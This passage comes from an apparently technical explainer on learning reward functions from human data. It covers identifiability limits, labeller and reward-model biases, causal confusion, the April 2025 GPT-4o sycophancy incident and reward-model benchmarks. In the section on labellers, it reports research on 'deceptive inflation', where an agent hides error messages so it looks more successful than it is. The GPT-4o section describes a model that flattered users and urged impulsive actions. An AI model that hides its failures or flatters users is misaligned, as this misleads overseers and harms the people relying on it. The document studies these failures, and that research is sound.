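The table shows that people who make mistakes can reveal more about the reward than people who never do. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. A perfect judge always picks the better of two outcomes, and would make the same choices if the best were worth only 1.5. Yet the difference can change the best policy. Suppose the robot must choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two. If the best outcome is worth 3, the toss is worth 1.5 on average and is the better choice. If the best outcome is worth 1.5, the toss is worth only 0.75 on average, and the middle outcome is better.

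Suppose the middle outcome is worth 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 1$, people prefer the best outcome to the middle one 88 percent of the time if the best is worth 3, and 62 percent of the time if it is worth 1.5. The size of the gap can therefore be inferred from how often people choose the worse outcome.

Perfect judges can reveal the relative sizes of rewards in other ways. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, using one action once is as good as using another twice, so the first action's reward must be $1 + \gamma$ times the second's. Perfect choices between gambles on whole trajectories would also determine the reward up to its scale and the shaping that trajectory comparisons allow, but labellers would have to weigh probabilities as well as outcomes.

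The advantage of noisy comparisons depends entirely on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose a labeller always knows which outcome is better but presses the wrong key one time in ten. The better outcome in every pair then wins 90 percent of the time, whatever the size of the gap. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair will place the middle outcome halfway between the other two. A coin toss between the best and worst outcomes will therefore look just as good as getting the middle outcome for certain, whether the best outcome is worth 1.5 or 3. More labels from the same person would reduce the variance of the estimate but would not correct this error.

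### When the environment changes

The best policy in the original environment is the same whether the two steps give rewards of 0 and 1 or 9 and −9, but the difference can matter a great deal if the environment changes.

Suppose the network's only inputs are the state and the action. During training, moving right from $s_0$ always led to $s_1$, so the network can represent the shaped reward by giving 9 for "right" in $s_0$ and −9 for "right" in $s_1$. Then someone builds a wall between the two states. A robot that pushes right stays in $s_0$, and the network gives it another 9 points. Pushing forever earns

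$$9 + 0.9 \times 9 + 0.9^2 \times 9 + \dots = \frac{9}{1-0.9} = 90,$$

while the true reward is zero. The robot keeps taking out the loan and never reaches the state where it would have to repay it. Suppose there is also a five-step detour to the goal, and the learned reward is correct along it. The detour is worth only $0.9^4 = 0.66$, so a policy trained on the learned reward stays at the wall.

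If the network also takes the next state as input, it can give the correct reward of 9 for reaching $s_1$ and 0 for staying in $s_0$. But its training data has no examples of a robot pushing right and staying in place, so it may give any number for that case. The extra input also allows redistribution between outcomes, which causes problems even when every step in the new environment is familiar.

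Take the slippery floor, where a forward step succeeds 90 percent of the time, and suppose the true reward for each attempt is 0. The robot then moves to a floor where the step succeeds 80 percent of the time. Let $x$ be the learned reward for a success and $y$ the learned reward for a slip. A learned reward that fits the old floor but wrongly pays 5 points per attempt on the new one has to satisfy

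$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0, \qquad 0.8x + 0.2y = 5.$$

The solution is $x = -5$ and $y = 45$. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a solution exists for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments. Whatever average reward we choose for the new environment, some reward function gives that average and still fits the old environment perfectly. Their theorem covers every data source that doesn't rule out redistribution, including all the demonstrations in the table. It doesn't cover comparisons of trajectories, because people can see which outcome happened, but these comparisons also don't determine the reward for steps that were impossible in the old environment.

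Skalse and Abate show that even a tiny difference between the environments can make the learned reward as wrong as their measure of error allows. In one of their examples, two rewards are equivalent on a slippery grid, where both favour going right, but on a firm grid one favours right and the other left. But the smaller the difference, the larger the rewards must be to have the same effect. If the new floor in the corridor has an 89 percent success rate, $x$ has to be −50 and $y$ has to be 450.

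A reward that depends only on the state and the action removes this problem, because it gives an action in a given state the same reward whatever the outcome. Potential shaping can still remain, as the wall example shows. The restriction is also safe only if the true reward has the same form, which may be why Fu and colleagues' state-only reward did badly on the running robot.

Changing the discount factor can cause a similar failure. Suppose the robot in $s_0$ has a second option, which ends the task at once and gives a reward of 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going through $s_1$ is worth 0.9 under both the original and the shaped reward, so the robot prefers that route. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the route is worth 0.95 under the original reward but only $9 - 0.95 \times 9 = 0.45$ under the shaped one, so a robot following the shaped reward chooses the second option. Skalse and Abate point out that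 engineers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, so such a mismatch is easy to introduce.

These worst-case results prove that a harmful reward fits the data, but not that training will find it. Which reward in a group the network learns depends on its architecture, regularisation and starting point, and there is little theory yet on how likely the bad ones are. The outcome can also fall between the best and worst cases, as it did with the reward transferred to the damaged ant.

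### When people do not behave as the model assumes

So far we have assumed that the algorithm uses the right model of how people produce the data. Skalse and Abate also work out how wrong that model can be before the algorithm infers a wrong reward.

The noisily optimal model tolerates some error about how the expert behaves, while a model that assumes perfect demonstrations tolerates none. In its most common form, the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$. If the expert's true $\beta$ is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, the inferred rewards are twice too large, but the ranking of policies is unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong $\beta$ is the only error this model tolerates if the whole ranking has to be right. If only the best policies matter, the model works for any expert who takes every action sometimes and the best ones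 most often. This requirement is much weaker, but a person with a consistent bad habit still doesn't meet it.

Errors about the environment are more dangerous, because a slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability can produce a large error in the reward, for the same reason that a slight change in the environment can. In these theorems, the error can be at least half the maximum possible, measured on a scale that ignores shaping and overall size. The theorem about transition probabilities applies to rewards that can depend on the next state, so restricting the reward's inputs may help here too.

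Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. Suppose one action is better than another by 0.01 points. With $\beta = 1$, the expert takes it 50.25 percent of the time, and if the preference were reversed, 49.75 percent. Even a thousand observed choices would not be enough to tell these cases apart reliably, so the algorithm may infer the exact opposite of the true reward. Such weak preferences may be rare, but Skalse and Abate show that considering only rewards above some minimum size does not solve the problem, because a large enough shaping term can bring both the true reward and its opposite up to that size without changing the expert's behaviour.

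Many studies find that people discount *hyperbolically*, giving a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$ instead of the $\gamma^t$ used in standard models. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and the later benefits are worth 30. With $k = 1$, the plan to buy and exercise is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. After the purchase, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better.

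Someone who does not foresee this change of mind buys the membership and never exercises. An algorithm that assumes people plan optimally with ordinary discounting can explain this only by inferring that the person doesn't mind buying memberships, or even enjoys it. Someone who does foresee the change of mind goes straight home, just as a person who gets nothing out of exercise would.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where tasks end within a fixed number of steps, unlimited data from such a person cannot determine the best policy under ordinary discounting, even with the correct model. The only exception is when both kinds of discounting give the next step the same weight. An assistant meant to help people carry out their long-term plans would therefore need information beyond their behaviour, such as what they say they want.

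### What other sources and environments can repair

Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources determine more about the reward together than either does alone if each determines something the other leaves open. For example, action values determine the average reward of an action but not how that reward differs between outcomes. The exact returns of whole trajectories determine those differences but leave some potential shaping undetermined.

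Most data sources from the same environment leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined. For example, with unlimited data and correct models, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine everything about the reward that noisily optimal demonstrations would. In practice data is limited, so demonstrations may still add useful information.

Data from a different environment can supply the missing information about the reward. In the original two-step task, the shaped reward of 9 for moving right fully explains the expert's behaviour. Once the wall is there, an expert maximising that reward would push against the wall forever, so an expert who takes the detour proves that the reward is wrong. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a precise condition under which two experts with the same reward, in different enough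 environments, determine it up to a constant. Engineers can then use that reward to find the best policy in other environments where it applies. The method fails when some variables are exogenous, meaning that they change independently of the agent's actions, as the weather does.

That result assumes complete knowledge of how both experts behave. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how it can fail with a limited number of demonstrations. The paper's example has two states, and the true reward is 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, the agent's actions don't affect where it goes next. In the second, only one action has any effect, and that effect is tiny. The precise condition holds, but both experts act almost at random because so little depends on their choices. Reversing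 the sign of the true reward therefore gives a reward that fits their behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1, an agent optimizing the reversed reward avoids that state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the environments differ. If the environments differ enough and the learned reward explains both experts well enough, that reward works almost as well as the true reward in any new environment. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the environment.

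This is compatible with the finding that even a tiny change can ruin a learned reward, because the assumptions differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider rewards of limited size that depend only on the state and the action, which rules out both redistribution and the enormous rewards needed for a tiny change to do such damage. An engineer who can justify those limits has good reason to expect a learned reward to keep working on a slightly slipperier floor, but a new wall is a much larger change.

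When several rewards fit the data, engineers can judge each option by its worst result under any of them, as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes. The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses this criterion to decide which of two policies is better. If the original and the shaped reward were the only candidates in the wall example, pushing the wall would earn 90 under one and 0 under the other, while the detour would earn 0.66 under both, so the cautious choice would be the detour. This method does not protect against a wrong model of the people who supplied the data, because the true reward may then not be among the candidates.

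## What errors do learned rewards make, and where do they come from?

Some errors in a learned reward remain no matter how much data developers collect, because several rewards fit the data equally well. Many others have causes that researchers can find and measure. The people who compare responses have biases, and a single score has to represent people who disagree. Comparisons don't record why a person preferred one response, so the network may reward the wrong feature. The language model that developers start from is also already biased towards some ideas.

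### What labellers reward

People who compare chatbot answers tend to slightly favour the one that agrees more with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to rate how much the responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user's claims. In Anthropic's crowdworker data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points among users of Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

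Agreement is often the right response, and the preference for it was often strongest in those cases. The preference is worrying when the user is wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points and Anthropic's crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment's annotators favoured disagreement by 2.3. The bias therefore depends on who does the labelling and what they think their job is. Even justified agreement can mislead a network. If it sees many cases where the user was right, it may learn that agreeing is good in general.

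*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Reward models show similar biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on questions for which each model gave the right answer the highest score. When the user's message also suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreeing with it 24 to 63 percent of the time. All five also rewarded confidence, preferring a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average.

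A reward model can be more biased than the people it is supposed to imitate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this with pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A language model first rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting were present in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

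Overall, the four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. They preferred the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time, usually because the models preferred the version with these features and people didn't. The models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so they still disagreed with the majority about 41 percent of the time on flattery.

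General language models acting as judges chose the flattering version much more often, about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. This matters because many developers now use such judges to label their data. The judge's instructions can increase the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour flattery, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model using instructions that either emphasised or played down these values. Emphasising them raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, a small effect given that the researchers had deliberately searched for values likely to cause it.

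In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when a bias among labellers leads to a reward that scores agreement above correction. Optimising a policy can then amplify the bias but can't create it.

Labellers also can't judge what they can't see, and a policy can benefit from this. Suppose an agent installs software and the labeller sees only the log. An agent that hides error messages will look more successful than it is, which Lang, Foote and colleagues call *deceptive inflation* (*When Your AIs Deceive You*, 2024). An agent that has done the job properly may also waste time producing evidence of its success, which they call *overjustification*. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback must produce at least one of these behaviours. If the algorithm knows exactly what the labeller could see, it can sometimes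 correct for this and recover the true return up to a constant. In other realistic cases, several different return functions fit the feedback.

### One score for people who disagree

*Hidden context* is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Eighty percent of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The other 20 percent badly need that information. The hidden context here is the user's income.

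Suppose 80 percent of students are high-income, and that leaving out the grant is worth 1 point to them and mentioning it is worth 0. For the other 20 percent, who are low-income, mentioning it is worth 20 points and leaving it out is worth 0. On average, mentioning the grant is worth $0.2 \times 20 = 4$ points and leaving it out is worth $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. But 80 percent of comparisons favour leaving it out, so a Bradley-Terry model scores that answer higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, regardless of how much the low-income students need the information.

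With more than two options, the result isn't simply a majority vote either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their *Borda count*. This is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b),$$

where $n$ is the number of options. Suppose 60 percent of labellers like short answers best, then medium ones, then long ones. The other 40 percent like medium answers best, then long ones, then short ones.

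| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote against medium | 60% | – | 0% |
| Share of the vote against short | – | 40% | 40% |
| Share of the vote against long | 60% | 100% | – |
| Borda count | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Fitted score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The medium answer scores highest, although 60 percent of labellers prefer the short answer to the medium one. The model predicts that 58 percent will choose the medium answer over the short one. If developers removed the long answers from the dataset, the short answer would score highest. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

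Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who like short answers claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the Borda counts would become 0.6 for short, 0.4 for medium and 0.5 for long, and their favourite would win.

The fitted ranking matches the average utilities if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Fitting a network to numerical ratings would recover it if people could rate responses consistently. Average utility isn't always the right target, because it can give a small group with extreme preferences too much influence.

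Their remedy is to have the network output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the network gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the predicted choice probability is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ suggests that people judge the response by different standards. Developers can then inspect such responses, or score each response by a low point in its distribution. For example, a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 has a 1st percentile of about −2.7, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2 has a 1st percentile of about 0.5. A cautious policy would choose the second.

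The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The network's training data didn't identify which criterion each labeller had used. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the network had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

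They also used "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 percent of these prompts. A second version of the method, which gives a probability to each of several possible scores, made this error for 32.1 percent of the prompts when it ranked answers by their average score, but for only 13.4 percent when it ranked them by the 1st percentile of their scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent either way, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. These figures measure how the reward models ranked prepared answers, not how a policy trained on the scores would behave.

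When developers know the source of the disagreement, they can train separate reward models, as Meta did for helpfulness and safety. The distribution is most useful when nobody recorded the source, such as when labellers interpreted the same instructions differently.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Even if all labellers agree and make no mistakes, their choices don't show which feature of the better behaviour mattered. A network can then predict the choices well from a feature that merely tends to accompany the right one, a problem known as *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to demonstrate this systematically in reward learning. In three simulated robot tasks, a program that knew the true reward labelled 52,326 comparisons without error. The researchers fitted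 a reward network to these comparisons, trained a policy on the network's reward and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

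The learned reward scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the fault was in the reward rather than the reinforcement learning algorithm. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two match in front of the face, but the signed difference is negative behind the head, so the robot got more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth than for feeding the person.

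In the reaching task, fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the data, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the policy. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the network had misused an input it needed.

Two other changes made the problem worse. When the program made mistakes like those of a human labeller, accuracy on new comparisons stayed high but the policies deteriorated. Some networks with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5 percent accuracy that had learned from less data. Hiding a relevant feature from the reward network did even more damage. In one version of the feeding task, policies succeeded 97 percent of the time if the reward network could observe the food, and 4 percent if it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth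 but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either.

These were small networks with lists of numbers as inputs, but language reward models make similar mistakes. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train their four reward models. When only one response used a list, labellers had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time, perhaps because better answers were also better organised. In the rewritten pairs, which separated each feature from the rest of the answer, people slightly disfavoured the features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs as other features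 that can attract unearned reward.

One remedy is to add training comparisons in which the rejected response has the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated a feature in rejected responses and trained the reward models to prefer the originally chosen ones. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent on average, but it rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery and from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists. The models had not overrated these two features before the added training, which led them to underrate both.

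Attempts to remove reward models' preference for long answers have also overcorrected. Fein and colleagues paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with right answers of about the same length, and then with right answers more than twice as long. An older reward model was much better at picking the right answer when that answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, did worse when the right answer was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer.

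Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. They average the hidden states of long answers and of short answers, take the difference and scale it to length 1, which gives a direction $p$ that represents length. They then remove the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along that direction:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

The final layer computes the score from $h'$, so it can no longer use that direction. This reduced the biases about length and hedging, and lowered accuracy on a standard benchmark by less than 1 percentage point on average. It failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because removing that direction also made the models less likely to favour agreement when the user was right. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that correcting one feature may only push the policy towards another, because reward models usually rely on several correlated features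 at once.

Asking people for reasons addresses the cause more directly, but written critiques are expensive. Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge model for critiques that resembled human ones. They also trained a second model to predict this reward for comparisons without a human critique, and kept updating it as the judge changed. The results were comparable to those from using human critiques for all the data.

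### What the starting model contributes

A reward model inherits value biases, as well as knowledge of language, from its starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This finds the highest-scoring token, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thinks to test.

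Earlier work with this method found that a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. To test whether this was part of a pattern, Christian and colleagues used lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency* (individual goals and success) or *communion* (relationships with others). Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. In another 27 versions, which asked about the *worst* thing instead of the best, the pattern reversed, as expected if it reflects values and not just familiarity with certain words.

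The difference was moderate, as both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. The families also differed on other moral vocabulary. For questions about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower.

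The researchers then looked for the same pattern in the language models themselves. Both the original Gemma and Llama models and the versions trained to follow instructions gave agency and communion words different probabilities, in the same directions as the reward models. A direct comparison of the two families used the idea behind direct preference optimisation, that the log-ratio of two models' probabilities acts as an implicit reward. On its own, this ratio can be large for a token that neither model would ever use. For example, probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion give a log-ratio of 6.9. The researchers therefore weighted it by the token's average probability:

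$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token and $q$ is Llama's. Of the 85,517 tokens in one such comparison, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, and the gap generally grew with size.

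Published reward models differ in many ways, so the strongest evidence about the starting model's influence comes from training runs in which only that model varied. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the two reward models differed most at the start of training. The gap narrowed as the Gemma-based model gradually raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained.

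The gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models shrank as the dataset grew from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, and training on about 100,000 largely offset it. Using a different source of comparisons made little difference. However, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones, and after 100,000 comparisons they still differed from both the Llama- and Gemma-based models. Another pair of Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the starting model's language abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

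The error is that the scores partly reflect the starting model when they are supposed to reflect the labellers. Neither family is simply wrong about the greatest thing ever, because that question has no correct answer. Public comparisons probably contain little evidence about love and freedom, so training on them would leave the starting model's associations in place. Single words are an unusual test, although earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers. The experiments measured reward scores, not the behaviour of policies trained on them, so the effect on a chatbot is less certain than the bias itself.

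### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a change in reward signals contributed to sycophantic behaviour in ChatGPT, which, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

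OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

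This can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have 0.2, the frank answer scores $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't include the real weights or how much each change contributed.

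User ratings have the same weaknesses as labellers' ratings, but more severely, because the user is the one being flattered and rates the answer before finding out whether the advice was any good. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Before its release, the update did well in automated evaluations, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in those ratings. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive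 user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models before release and base more of its training on users' long-term satisfaction.

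## How can one tell whether a learned reward is good enough?

Tests of reward models can miss faults, just as OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did. The usual test measures accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends on which response scores higher, not on the size of the gap. Scores of 5.0 and 4.9 count the same as scores of 5.0 and −3. Misranking two nearly equal answers also counts as much as preferring a dangerous answer to a safe one. Calibration checks like those of Bai and colleagues take the gaps into account, but only for the kinds of response in the test.

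Accuracy is also an average over the tested pairs, while training favours the responses with the highest scores. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, and a reward model ranks 999 of them correctly but puts a string of nonsense at the top. The model gets only the 999 pairs containing the nonsense wrong, out of 499,500 possible pairs, so its accuracy is 99.8 percent, but a policy that maximises its score will write only that nonsense.

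Even a modest change in the type of response can make a strong reward model do worse than a fixed rule. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork-Reward-V2, the series that Liu and colleagues trained on filtered public comparisons, on 291 pairs of chatbot responses in which people had clearly preferred one response. People chose the response that drew on the chatbot's memories of them 45 percent of the time, so always picking the other response would have been right 55 percent of the time. The reward model was right 52.9 percent of the time. It chose the response that used the memories 81 percent of the time when it could read them, but only 20 percent of the time when it could not. It seems to have rewarded any use of the memories, whether or not the person wanted it.

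*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both responses are good by general standards but only one meets a particular user's wishes. The same Skywork model picked that response 67 to 72 percent of the time, and the best of the 22 systems tested reached 76 percent. The main test did not give general-purpose reward models the user's history, so some of their errors come from missing information rather than poor judgement.

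### RewardBench 2

Developers who choose between reward models usually start with a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model scores four responses to each prompt, only one of which is right, and passes if that one scores highest. Guessing gives 25 percent, compared with 50 percent on a test with pairs. About 70 percent of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, so a model is less likely to have trained on them.

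The last column of the table shows the scores of the Skywork model, which leads the benchmark's published ranking.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct answer | 77.6 |
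| Safety | 450 | It handles a risky request properly, usually by declining | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Several responses are right | 81.2 |

Programs tested whether some responses obeyed their rules, two language models had to agree on whether others were accurate, and the researchers checked every mathematics example by hand.

The "ties" domain tests the size of the gaps between scores, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If a model gives red 6, green 3 and brown 2, the order is correct, but red and green are 3 points apart while green and brown are only 1 point apart. Training a policy on these scores would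 push it more strongly towards always saying "red" than away from wrong answers.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The leading model averages 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and *Skill-RM* (June 2026) still gives this as the highest score among the scalar reward models it compares. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5 but scored 89.8 on mathematics. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that it can still separate the best models. The lab's *RewardBench* entry lists the older benchmark as saturated. RM-Bench is also close to its limit, with a top score of 96.0 reported in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

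Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models to find out which choices matter. The starting model affected scores greatly, and so did the amount of training it had received after learning to predict text. Reward models built on the basic version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored at most 64.9, while those built on Meta's instruction-following version reached 72.8. The corresponding scores for Qwen 2.5 were 68.2 and 73.3. Reward models also inherited particular strengths from their starting models. A Qwen-based reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 71.6 on mathematics, ahead of a Llama-based one with 70 billion.

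The experiments also cast doubt on the custom of training on the comparisons only once. For eight of the 18 combinations of starting model and data, the best model had been trained on them twice. A third pass rarely helped. In one setting, the scores after one, two and three passes were 60.0, 63.5 and 61.9. With a much higher learning rate, they fell from 55.6 to 52.9 and then 49.8.

### Does a high score predict a better policy?

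Whether a learned reward is good enough depends on how developers use it. In *best-of-N* sampling, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Malik and colleagues had a version of Tulu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick one response per prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results. The team deliberately used a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice hardly mattered.

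The results were different with reinforcement learning. The team trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu, deliberately made poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
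| 3 built on Meta's instruction-following Llama | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The two columns of results come from different sets of tests, so results can be compared only within a column. Very bad reward models produced bad policies, but above a score of about 50, higher scores did not improve the policy further. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, yet they hardly improved the policy. Weakening the KL penalty did not fix this.

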